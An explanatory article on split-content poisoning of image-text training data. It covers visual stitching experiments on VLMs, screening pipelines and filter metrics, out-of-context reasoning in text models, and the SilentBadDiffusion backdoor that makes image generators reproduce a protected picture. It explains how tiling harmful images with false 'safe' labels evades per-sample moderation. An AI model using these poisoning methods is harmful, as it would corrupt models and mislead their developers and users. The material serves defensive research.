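# Harmful images split across training samples, and the limits of screening samples one at a time

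## Image-text training data, poisoning and the screening of samples

Split-content poisoning is a way of adding harmful images to the training data of multimodal AI models, which learn from images and text together. Each image is split into fragments, which may be pieces of the image or single visual elements from it, and each fragment goes into a separate training sample. No fragment looks harmful alone, so the method works against safety screening that judges samples one at a time.

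A safety filter that removes a photograph of a bloody scene can miss most of the same photograph when someone cuts it into small tiles and submits each tile as a separate sample labelled "safe". One tile might show bare wall, another part of a sleeve, and another a dark patch that could be paint. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, ran a test of this kind with 20 violent or sexual images. The OpenAI Moderation API, a commercial service that flags harmful content, flagged all 20 whole pictures, but only about 9% of the tiles when the researchers cut each picture into an eight-by-eight grid. They then trained models on the remaining tiles. The models favoured the planted label for the complete pictures well above chance, although the training data contained no complete picture. The researchers attribute this to visual stitching, a vision-language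 model's ability to combine visual information from separate training samples that share the same text.

The filter did not clearly fail on any single tile. A picture of bare wall is harmless, and a filter that removed every picture of a wall or a sleeve would leave little to train on. The harm lies in the set of tiles and their shared label, so checking tiles one at a time cannot detect it. The demonstration is small, and Zhou and colleagues call it a proof of concept, but it shows the problem clearly.

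### Image-text pairs and the models that learn from them

An image-text pair is a training sample made up of an image and the caption, label or answer that the model learns to link to it. Many pairs come from the web, where the text is often alt-text, a short description of the image for readers who cannot see it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe building a public data set for image generators from 2.9 billion raw pairs. More than 2.8 billion of those came with alt-text, which they call noisy. That is too many captions for people to read, and anyone who can put images on the web can add pairs to such a collection.

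Training usually has two stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on data for a particular task or field. In the experiment above, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned existing open models on small sets of tiles, so their result applies most directly to developers who fine-tune on outside data. In a pretraining run, the tiles would be mixed with hundreds of millions of unrelated samples, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain.

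Three kinds of model learn from image-text pairs, and they use the pairs differently.

A contrastive model learns to tell which text belongs to which image. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of N pairs and considers all N × N combinations of an image and a text. With four pairs there are 16 combinations, of which 4 are real and 12 are wrong. Training adjusts both parts so that the two lists of numbers become more alike for the real combinations and less alike for the wrong ones. CLIP outputs only a score for how well an image and a text fit, not new text or images. It can classify a photograph by scoring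 it against the names of the possible classes and taking the best match.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. VLMs often contain part of a contrastive model. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in Zhou and colleagues' study, joins CLIP's image part to a language model, so whatever CLIP learned about pictures, right or wrong, passes into the VLM. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses this route to steer what the whole model writes by poisoning only the image part.

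A text-to-image generator works in the other direction, from a written description to a picture. Most current generators learn by removing noise. *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives a typical recipe. A separate component first compresses the training image into a smaller array of numbers, z. The training procedure mixes z with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and learns to predict z − ε, the image minus the noise. Once trained, the generator starts from noise and moves step by step towards a new image that matches the text. The generator in *Mage-Flow* also contains another kind of model, a VLM with fixed parameters that encodes the caption.

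Poisoning makes a contrastive model give wrong scores and a VLM write wrong or unwanted sentences, while in an image generator it affects the pictures. A test for one of these effects is therefore little help in detecting the others. Contrastive models can also help people screen a data set. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which documents an image generator, describes using two of them to throw out pairs whose text does not match the image.

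### What a poisoner may want

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The adversary does not need access to the training code or the finished model.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. NIST dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A model with a backdoor handles images without the trigger normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a filter for poisoned image-text data, distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning. Both teach the model a false link between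 image and text and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, but targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The tiles of the bloody scene didn't need one either, since the unaltered picture, or a written description of it, was enough to bring out the planted label.

NIST's taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training, but it also notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets that developers use. The real cases it lists are a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and a poisoning of the malware service VirusTotal. None of them involved image-text pairs or images split into fragments.

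Poisoners of image-text data can have quite different aims, and a defence that suits one may be useless against another.

The simplest poisoning attack teaches the model a wrong label, so that it calls one thing by the name of another or describes something dangerous as safe. NIST observes that a poisoner who controls the labels only needs to insert several samples with the false label, a method known as label flipping. When the whole image is mislabeled, the text does not match the picture, and a filter that compares the two has a fair chance of catching it. Splitting the image into fragments removes much of this mismatch, because "safe" is a reasonable label for a tile of bare wall even when it is false for the whole scene.

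A poisoner may instead want to teach a model knowledge that its builders tried to keep out by removing a class of material from the training data. The labels can be entirely true, so a check for mismatched text would find nothing even on a complete image, and screening has to rely on recognising the content. Zhou and colleagues present their work as a warning about this aim, but their safety experiment is closer to the wrong-label case because they assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe" arbitrarily. Their companion experiment with harmless pictures of food, animals and landmarks gives better evidence about teaching knowledge. They gave each picture an invented code and trained models only on tiles of the picture paired with that code. Most of the models then ranked the right code highly when shown the full picture, but they did so much less reliably when given only the name of the thing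 pictured, such as "pizza". A VLM can therefore learn a new association from pieces of an image. Whether it could learn a dangerous body of knowledge in the same way is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

With a text-to-image generator, the poisoner may want the model to reproduce a particular image, such as a protected photograph or a picture that would be illegal to publish. Success is then judged by visually comparing the output with the original. Aubin and colleagues note that duplicate samples lead models to memorise, and that this is a pressing concern for generators that learn by removing noise. Builders remove duplicates partly for that reason. A poisoner who works with fragments would have to make the model reproduce the picture without putting repeated copies of it in the data.

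NIST also describes poisoning that aims to ruin a model's performance on all inputs. Developers can usually detect the resulting drop in accuracy with standard performance measures. This kind of poisoning has little to do with hidden content.

### Embeddings, recall and false positives

Most methods for comparing samples rely on embeddings, such as those CLIP produces. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For lists scaled to length 1, it equals the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions.

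Suppose a data set holds 1,000 pairs, 20 of them poisoned. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but here each image has only two. The defender has found one poisoned picture, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and decides to remove every pair whose image has a similarity to it above 0.9. The filter removes a picture at (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, but keeps one at (0.8, −0.6), which has a similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. In total, it removes 65 pairs, 16 of them poisoned and 49 harmless.

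Poison recall is the share of poisoned samples that a filter removes, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The clean false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it removes by mistake, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Neither figure is enough on its own to judge a filter, since one that deletes the entire data set has a recall of 100%.

A false-positive rate that looks small often means removing many harmless samples. In this example, three out of four removed pairs were harmless. If the same 20 poisoned pairs were in a set of one million, a filter with the same two rates would delete about 50,000 harmless pairs to catch 16 poisoned ones. The filter also doesn't remove harmless samples at random. Li and colleagues warn in their report on TraceGuard that unequal removal across sources can change the make-up of the remaining data.

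Recall has a different weakness, because researchers can compute it only if they know which samples are poisoned. Published recall figures therefore come from data that researchers poisoned themselves, and are established only for the attacks they tried. Even when recall is high, the few poisoned samples that the filter misses may be enough for an attack to work. Careful studies therefore also train a model on the filtered data and report the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the poisoner wanted. In their TraceGuard tests, Li and colleagues found attacks that still worked after nine-tenths of the poisoned samples were removed.

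### The order of a screening pipeline

Screening follows roughly this order. Builders first collect pairs from web crawls, public data sets and outside suppliers. Classifiers then moderate each sample by looking at that sample alone, and other per-sample filters drop images that are too small, too ugly or badly captioned. Duplicate removal compares samples with one another, but only to find copies. Corpus-level filtering removes samples based on how they relate to the rest of the data set, for example when the same unusual phrase accompanies many unrelated pictures. The builders then train the model, and some defences work during training by reducing the effect of suspicious samples on what it learns. Finally, the builders test the finished model for behaviour that the earlier steps failed to prevent. In their survey, Li and colleagues similarly group poisoning defences by whether they act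 before, during or after training, and note that those acting after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of data known to be clean.

Real pipelines vary in order and leave steps out. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on another image generator, puts the safety classifier after duplicate removal. Aubin and colleagues put it before, and because they published counts for every stage one can see how much each step removed:

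| Stage in MONET | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Raw collection | 2.9 billion |
| After first filters for resolution and visual appeal, and removal of copies within each source | 121.1 million |
| After safety filtering | 118.6 million |
| After removal of copies across the merged sources | 111.5 million |
| After filters for resolution, source and watermarks | 103.8 million |

Safety filtering was deliberately strict and removed about 2% of the merged pool. Three classifiers examined each image, and a flag from any one of them was enough to remove it. A separate model detected copies by giving each image an embedding of 512 numbers. If two images had a similarity above 0.75, the builders kept only one. They kept both images if the similarity was lower, to preserve variety, so different frames from one photo series stayed in, for example. Two tiles from opposite corners of a photograph share no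 pixels, so there is no particular reason to expect a copy detector to connect them.

Only one of the safety steps compared images with one another. Aubin and colleagues took a small set of known sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, used embeddings to find the 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered pool, and inspected them by hand. They found nothing harmful. This is good evidence that the classifiers missed few complete pictures of this kind, but much weaker evidence about fragments. A tile showing only a wall or a sleeve may have an embedding far from that of the picture it came from, and an inspector who found the tile would see nothing harmful in it.

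## How a vision-language model joins fragments from separate samples

The main evidence on how visual stitching works comes from the companion experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who paired tiles of harmless pictures with invented codes. They published this work in June 2025 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

### The experiment with harmless pictures

The researchers collected 20 pictures of food, 20 of animals and 20 of landmarks, each with its own code of letters and digits. They cut each picture into 4, 16 or 64 tiles, so a set of 20 pictures became 80, 320 or 1,280 training samples. For comparison, they also trained models on the uncut pictures.

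Invented codes make the results easier to interpret than real labels would. A model that answers "pizza" when shown a pizza may have learned to do so before the experiment. No model had encountered the codes before, so anything a model learned about them must have come from the training samples.

The study covers 20 models from seven open families, including Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They range from about one billion to 90 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After training, each model had to output the code in two tests. The full-picture test gave it the uncut picture, and the name test gave it only words such as "pizza" or "Eiffel Tower".

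### Mean rank

Zhou and colleagues scored both tests by mean rank. For each picture, the model gives every code in the set a probability. The rank of the correct code is the number of codes that the model considers more probable, so a rank of 0 means that the correct code came first. The mean rank is the average over all n pictures:

mean rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose a set has five pictures, with the codes A to E. For the pizza picture, the model gives these codes probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Two codes have higher probabilities than the correct code, C, so its rank is 2. If the ranks for the other four pictures are 0, 0, 1 and 0, the mean rank is 3/5, or 0.6.

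With 20 candidates, a model that has learned nothing is equally likely to put the correct code at any position from 0 to 19. Its expected mean rank is (0 + 19)/2 = 9.5, the chance level in all the harmless-image experiments. With two candidates, as in the later experiment with "safe" and "unsafe", the expected mean rank by chance is 0.5.

Mean rank can detect learning that the model's ordinary answers don't show. A code that climbs from tenth place to second has become much more probable, although the model will still usually give a different one. But mean rank doesn't measure how often the model is right. A mean rank of 1.9 over 20 pictures could mean that the correct code came first for 18 pictures and tenth for two, or that it came first for two and second for 18. The model's top choice would be right 18 times in the first case and only twice in the second. Anyone assessing the practical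 danger of a planted label also needs the share of correct answers.

### Giving the code from a picture and from a name

Almost every model did well in the full-picture test. Most reached a mean rank near 0, especially with 4 or 16 tiles per picture. The worst mean rank, from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on food pictures split into 64 tiles, was still below 3.

Landmarks gave the best results and food the worst. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to distinctive detail, since a small piece of a famous building can identify it, while a small piece of a meal could belong to many dishes. Their preliminary check supports this explanation by ruling out greater familiarity with landmarks. Before training on the codes, they had four of the models name the uncut pictures. Landmarks had the worst mean ranks, between 0.40 and 1.65, compared with 0.05 to 0.35 for food and 0 for animals.

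The name test was much harder. With 64 tiles, most models scored close to chance on food and animals, and the exceptions came from the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families. Cutting up the pictures was only part of the difficulty. After training on uncut pictures, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion) did well, but some other models still struggled.

To pass the name test, a model has to combine two links it learned separately. Earlier training linked the word "pizza" to a certain kind of picture, and the new training linked pieces of one such picture to a code. The model must now go from the word to the code, a link that no training sample contains. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) documents a similar difficulty. Models there learned to link a person's image to a name, and the name to the person's favourite number. They could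 be accurate on each link and still fail to give the number when given the image.

Other work suggests that knowledge learned from images does not transfer easily to text. In preliminary fine-tuning experiments in *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, training on written questions consistently improved answers to questions about pictures, but training on picture questions helped less reliably with written ones. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports on models that can draw a film poster from memory but cannot describe it accurately. It calls such a gap unsurprising in systems built by attaching an image component to a finished language model, and LLaVA is one such system. However, the InternVL3 models in Zhou and colleagues' study learned from text and images together, and they were not among the exceptions in the 64-tile name test.

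A planted association is more likely to appear when a user submits the original picture than when a user only writes about its subject, so someone protecting a model could easily miss it by testing with written questions alone.

### Is it only memory of the tiles?

The full picture contains every tile, so a model that has memorised the tiles along with their code may recognise them in it without having joined anything. Zhou and colleagues describe the full-picture test as mostly a matter of memorising tiles and retrieving the code by visual similarity. The results also fit this explanation, since models did best on landmarks, where one tile can be enough to identify the place, and worse as the tiles became smaller.

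The sceptic's objection doesn't matter for an attack that only plants a wrong label on a particular photograph, since such an attack may work through memory of the tiles alone. It matters more if the poisoner wants the model to use what it has learned when the picture is absent.

A model can't pass the name test by matching pixels, since a word contains none, but it could pass by relying on one clear tile. If a single tile shows a recognisable slice of pizza, the model can link the code to "pizza" through that tile and ignore the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with ambiguous tiles, from which a model could not at first tell what the picture showed.

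In one of these experiments, researchers trained models on pictures split into 16 tiles and repeatedly asked them to name the subject of an ambiguous tile. The correct name ranked low at first and rose as training went on. It rose most in Qwen2-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which were also the best at stitching with tiles of this size. The training samples contained codes but no names such as "dog" or "donuts". A model that learns to connect a plain patch of fur with "dog" probably does so through the shared code, which also accompanies tiles where the dog is easy to see.

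This is the best evidence in the study that models join information across samples. But training on hundreds of animal tiles might also make a model better at identifying animal tiles in general, including tiles from pictures that were not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues report no control with such tiles, which would have settled the question. Still, general improvement seems the less likely explanation, because the training gave the models no feedback on names.

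In the other experiment, the researchers removed the clearer tiles and trained models only on the ambiguous ones. Performance fell but stayed well above chance, so a few revealing tiles can't account for the whole effect. The result is weaker evidence against the memory explanation for the full-picture test, because the full picture also contains the ambiguous tiles the models trained on.

An ambiguous tile may also carry a faint clue, and faint clues can add up. Suppose a tile fits a pizza 1.5 times as well as it fits a pancake. On its own, that is almost useless. If ten such tiles share a code, and their clues are independent, the combined odds are

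1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

in favour of pizza. Tiles from one photograph are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, and the study does not show that VLMs perform any such calculation. The example only shows how a group of tiles can identify a picture when no tile in the group does.

### What the results suggest about the mechanism

The models could link tiles to the picture they came from without being told where each tile belonged. Zhou and colleagues tried adding each tile's position to its text, which should help a model that reassembles the picture from its tiles. The models did worse with 4 or 16 tiles, and the change made little difference with 64, where performance was already near chance. This is only weak evidence against reassembly, because a whole picture has no row or column of its own, and the extra text may have made the training samples less like the test.

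Surprisingly, in the name test, models trained on quarters of pictures, the largest tiles, consistently did better than models trained on whole pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cutting works here as data augmentation, a standard technique in which developers crop or alter training images to add variety. When four different views share one code, a model may be less likely to associate the code with an accidental detail and more likely to associate it with what the views have in common. The researchers also trained for different lengths of time on whole pictures and on tiles, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of cutting.

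If the augmentation explanation is right, visual stitching is closely related to ordinary generalisation. Zhou and colleagues note that stitching helps VLMs apply what they have learned to unseen images. Developers may then find it hard to remove the ability without also damaging generalisation, although nobody appears to have tested this.

Performance on the name test improved with model size, but only up to a point. The smallest models, such as Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and InternVL3 with 1 billion, consistently failed. Qwen2-VL stopped improving at 7 billion parameters, and InternVL3 with 8 billion did about as well as the larger version. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small models lack capacity, while large ones overfit, learning the training samples so exactly that they generalise less well.

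Mid-sized models may also have succeeded because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers used the same rate for every size and supported this choice with a sensitivity test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger and smaller models might have done better with rates chosen for them. The size results are therefore weak evidence that a very large model is safer.

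The advantage of the Qwen families is also hard to explain. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that it comes from two features, a system for recording positions that treats height, width and time separately, and training on images at many resolutions. They did not test these features one at a time. InternVL3 also handles images at varying resolutions but lacked the same advantage with very small tiles, so varied resolution alone is probably not enough.

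### Unstable results and answers that never appear

Zhou and colleagues describe visual stitching as highly unstable, especially with small tiles. Scores could swing considerably during a single training run. But repeated runs of Qwen2-VL 7B with different random starting conditions gave consistent results, so the effect is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate. At some of the rates tested, Qwen2-VL 7B failed the name test completely, even after training on whole pictures. This makes an attack harder for a poisoner, who usually cannot control how a developer trains the model. But a trial run that shows no stitching does not prove the data set safe, because the same data might behave differently with other settings.

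The improved ranks also did not always lead the models to give the correct code. In the abstract for the NeurIPS version, Zhou and colleagues write that models can state the correct codes from either full pictures or text. Their detailed results for text are weaker. The probability of the correct code rose during training, but the code was still difficult to obtain when the models answered freely from a name. A planted association can therefore exist in a model without appearing in a handful of test answers. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers is a more sensitive test, but users of commercial models often don't have access to those probabilities.

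### The precedent in text models

Researchers had already found that language models could combine evidence scattered across their written training data. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that is not in the prompt, the text it receives when it answers. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to 2023 experiments by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When addressed as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

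In that experiment, the training data stated the relevant fact outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that no document states. The motivating case was a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves indirect evidence in other documents. Each training document in the study depends on a hidden fact, z, without revealing it. The test questions also depend on z but take a different form from the documents. The model sees none of the documents while it answers, so to answer correctly it must either have inferred z during training or reconstruct it from what it remembers.

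In their best-known task, the researchers replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the distance from each unnamed city to known ones. A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, leaves a circle of possible places on the globe, but several distances together can narrow the possibilities to one. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the unnamed city so that the model could not infer the answer from a nearby city. When asked what the unnamed city was, the model gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer to choose between typical foods from the city's country and from neighbouring countries, giving the correct food a probability of 57%.

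A task with coins shows more directly that no single document held the answer. The researchers trained models to predict flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A single flip is almost no evidence of which coin produced it, and telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' estimates were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin reliably gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. From this difference, the researchers correctly identified which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on, and did so for all 8 of the more capable GPT-4 models.

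Memory of individual samples is a much weaker explanation here than for the full-picture test. A picture of a pizza contains the tiles from training, but the question "What country is City 50337 in?" contains no distances. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5 and asked it to answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than merely recalling documents and working out the answer at the end.

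Every tile in the visual experiments carries its picture's code, and the name "City 50337" serves as the same kind of label in the distance task. Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks tested whether such a label is necessary. Models were trained on pairs of numbers produced by two hidden functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and the samples named neither function. When asked to pick out the two functions afterwards, the models did poorly, but better than chance. A shared label therefore makes joining much easier, but some joining may be possible without one. The training samples still had a common format, which could have served as a weak label. Whether a VLM could join image fragments that have different captions is an open question, and the answer matters for any defence that searches for repeated text.

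Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated hidden facts, and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. They also created their training data for the experiments, with few distractions, whereas real training data contains many irrelevant documents. Zhou and colleagues describe visual stitching as a visual form of the same ability, and their tile experiments also used specially made data with few distractions.

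### Later experiments with text and with newer models

In a follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the direction of the Pangolin experiment. They trained models on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without examples of how the chatbots talk, then showed the models sample answers and asked for a name. After one or more answers in German, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% with no examples. It could not identify the other two chatbots, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and one that favoured words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

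Imran and colleagues propose two explanations, and both could apply to tiles. The model may reason in hidden steps, first from the German answers to the description "speaks German" and then to the name. Alternatively, training may have moved the internal representations of the name and the description close together, so that activating one also activates the other. With tiles, a model might reason from a tile to a code and then to a subject, or the representations of all three might have become close. A model that reasons in steps should be able to identify which chatbot would not have given an answer, while closeness alone would not be enough. The experiments so far do not settle which explanation is right.

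Researchers have also found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century, and it began to behave more generally as if it belonged to that century, according to the summary in Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). A moderator would have no reason to remove an old bird name, but the model picked up the names' shared period from the set as a whole.

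These wider effects are not easy to foresee. Terry trained two versions of a Qwen language model on roughly a hundred short answers each, all naming a favourite sports team. One version's answers named teams from coastal states, and the other's named teams from the American South. He expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed from the original model's, but in similar ways and with no clear tilt to either side. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or made them less coherent. So even someone who reads every sample and correctly identifies the common theme may be wrong about its effect.

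There may be more order in how far such effects spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trained behaviour inside the subject of their training and outside it. They used the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the results fall close to a straight line:

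probit(rate outside) ≈ a × probit(rate inside) + b

Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared approximately the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so when the trained behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less well. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers lowered the slope a. The model still learned the behaviour within the original subject but carried less of it over to other subjects. Nobody seems to have looked for a similar line in visual stitching, where it might relate performance on the full-picture test to performance on the name test.

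Zhou and colleagues tested only open models available by early 2025 and suggested testing commercial models next. As of October 2026, no independent replication or test on newer VLMs seems to have appeared. GPT-4 joined scattered evidence better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o did better than its smaller version, which gives some reason to expect more stitching from today's stronger models. Among open VLMs, however, stitching did not improve steadily with size. Until someone repeats the tile experiments on current models, developers who use them have to treat their susceptibility as unknown.

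## How image generators recombine elements learned from separate pictures

A text-to-image generator can combine things that appeared only in separate training pictures. If some training pictures show cows and others show candlesticks, the generator may be able to draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, even though no training picture contains that scene. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, or composition for short. It is a large part of what makes generators useful, but it also means that excluding a picture from the training data does not necessarily prevent the model from generating it.

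An image generator can combine concepts without the shared label that visual stitching needs to tie together the tiles of one picture. The model learns each concept from its own pictures and the words paired with them, and the user joins the concepts by naming them in one prompt. A defender who searches a data set for a suspicious code repeated across samples would find nothing that links pictures of cows to pictures of candlesticks.

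### Combinations missing from the training data

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) defines composition by comparing the combinations of concepts that the training data covers, Ω_supp, with those for which the model produces the right kind of image, Ω_comp. A model composes if Ω_comp contains all of Ω_supp and at least one other combination. For example, a model trained on images of standing cows, jumping cows and standing dogs, but no jumping dogs, composes if it can draw all three and also a jumping dog.

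*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tests a generator trained on Flickr pictures with requests outside its training data, such as a cow jumping over a candlestick. The researchers found two training captions that mentioned both a cow and a candlestick. One described a page of crests in an old book, and neither described a cow jumping over a candlestick. They also found that words of the same kind, such as two animals or two actions, produced much more similar activity inside the model than words of different kinds. A model that represents animals separately from actions could plausibly pair any animal with any action, although similarity alone doesn't prove that this model works that way.

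*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) examines which training data encourages composition. The researchers crossed the values of different visual skills in a grid, as one might cross ten colours with ten shapes to get 100 combinations. They trained models on some combinations and tested them on the rest. The number of distinct combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. In the example of colours and shapes, a thousand pictures spread over 50 combinations would probably teach a model more about the missing combinations than several thousand spread over ten.

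Filtering one unwanted combination out of a data set leaves the others in place, and the model may learn from those how to combine elements, including the ones in the removed combination. The grid experiment was controlled, so it does not measure how strong this effect is in data collected from the web.

### SilentBadDiffusion

An attacker can exploit composition by choosing elements that together make up a particular picture. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, appear to have given the first formal account of such an attack, which they named SilentBadDiffusion. In their scenario, a picture's copyright owner wants to sue the company behind a generator, and plants training samples that will lead the generator to reproduce the picture.

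In split-content poisoning of an image generator, the fragments can be the visual elements of a protected picture. An attacker places each element in a different training image, with a caption that describes that image accurately. The data set never contains the protected picture itself, but after training, a prompt that mentions all the elements can lead the model to draw them in one image.

Wang and colleagues state the attack as two conditions. Let F(a, b) be the similarity of two images, p the protected picture and g the picture that the trained model generates. The attack succeeds if

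F(g, p) > δ

and, for every poisoned training image s,

F(s, p) < τ

The generated picture must be similar enough to the original to count as a copy (threshold δ), while the similarity of every poisoned sample to the original must stay below a limit (τ). The researchers measured similarity with a copy-detection model and set δ at 0.5, a level that earlier research had linked to copying. They set τ so that no poisoned image would resemble the protected picture more than the closest harmless image in the data set did.

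For example, suppose the closest harmless image has a similarity of 0.49 to the protected picture, and three poisoned images score 0.44, 0.35 and 0.28. If the trained model produces a picture that scores 0.56, the attack meets both conditions. Wang and colleagues measured averages close to 0.49 and 0.44 for pictures of Pokémon characters. Comparing each sample with the protected picture is therefore unlikely to single out the poisoned ones, although copy detection may do better when it compares related samples with one another.

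The attack challenges the common copyright argument that a model cannot reproduce a work it was never trained on. The owner might still lose in court, because a similarity above 0.5 is a researcher's measure, not a legal finding, and a judge might be unsympathetic to an owner who had planted the evidence.

### How often the attack worked

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators, on poisoned data. In the main tests, they targeted 20 of the Pokémon pictures and 20 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial generator. For each target, they generated 100 pictures and measured the attack success rate, the share with a similarity to the target above 0.5. With 15% of the training data poisoned, this rate averaged 37% for the Pokémon pictures and 55% for the Midjourney ones.

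Few poisoners could supply 15% of a serious training set, so the researchers also kept the number of poisoned samples at an average of 118 and added more harmless ones:

| Harmless samples | Attack success rate | Share of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.17% | 2.34% |
| 10,000 | 15.67% | 1.19% |
| 30,000 | 4.62% | 0.40% |
| 60,000 | 1.13% | 0.20% |

The paper's abstract correctly reports that models trained on 0.20% poisoned data can produce copyrighted images, but only about one picture in a hundred passed the threshold. One may be enough for a copyright owner who needs a single exhibit for a lawsuit. The rate would be of little use to a poisoner who wanted ordinary users to encounter the picture, because it applies only to the special prompt. With other prompts, the poisoned models performed much like models trained on clean data, as is usual with a backdoor.

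In a set of 100 million pairs, 0.20% would be 200,000 poisoned samples. It is unknown whether an attack on a set that size would need that many, because the largest test used about 60,000 pairs.

The paper's title refers to a comparison of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5. With 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate for the Midjourney pictures rose from 18% in version 1.1 to 48% in version 1.4, then fell to 45% in version 1.5. The Pokémon pictures followed the same pattern. Later versions also produced their first close copy after less training. Wang and colleagues attribute the trend to better composition, and cite other research that rated version 1.5 slightly below version 1.4.

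The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment compares only five versions from one closely related series, which differ mainly in how much further training they received. Their ability to memorise may have improved along with their ability to compose, and the experiment does not separate the two. The attack needs both, because a copy detector will flag the output only if the model reproduces the particular elements of the protected picture, not just any bird and any hat.

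### A follow-up and the missing tests

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, repeated the attack on two new data sets. With 15% of the data poisoned, the original method had a success rate of 16.78% on Style, a collection of pictures in six artistic styles, and 51.20% on DiffusionDB, a collection made with Stable Diffusion. The DiffusionDB rate may be higher partly because the models under attack were also versions of Stable Diffusion, and pictures made by a closely related model may be easier to reproduce.

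The repeat also found lower success rates than the original study on the older data. At the same share of poisoned samples, Yang and colleagues measured 16% for the Pokémon pictures and 36% for the Midjourney ones. They ran ten attacks per setting, compared with 20 by Wang and colleagues, and success varies a lot with the choice of picture. The attack works outside the laboratory that invented it, but a single percentage is a poor guide to how well it will work on a new target.

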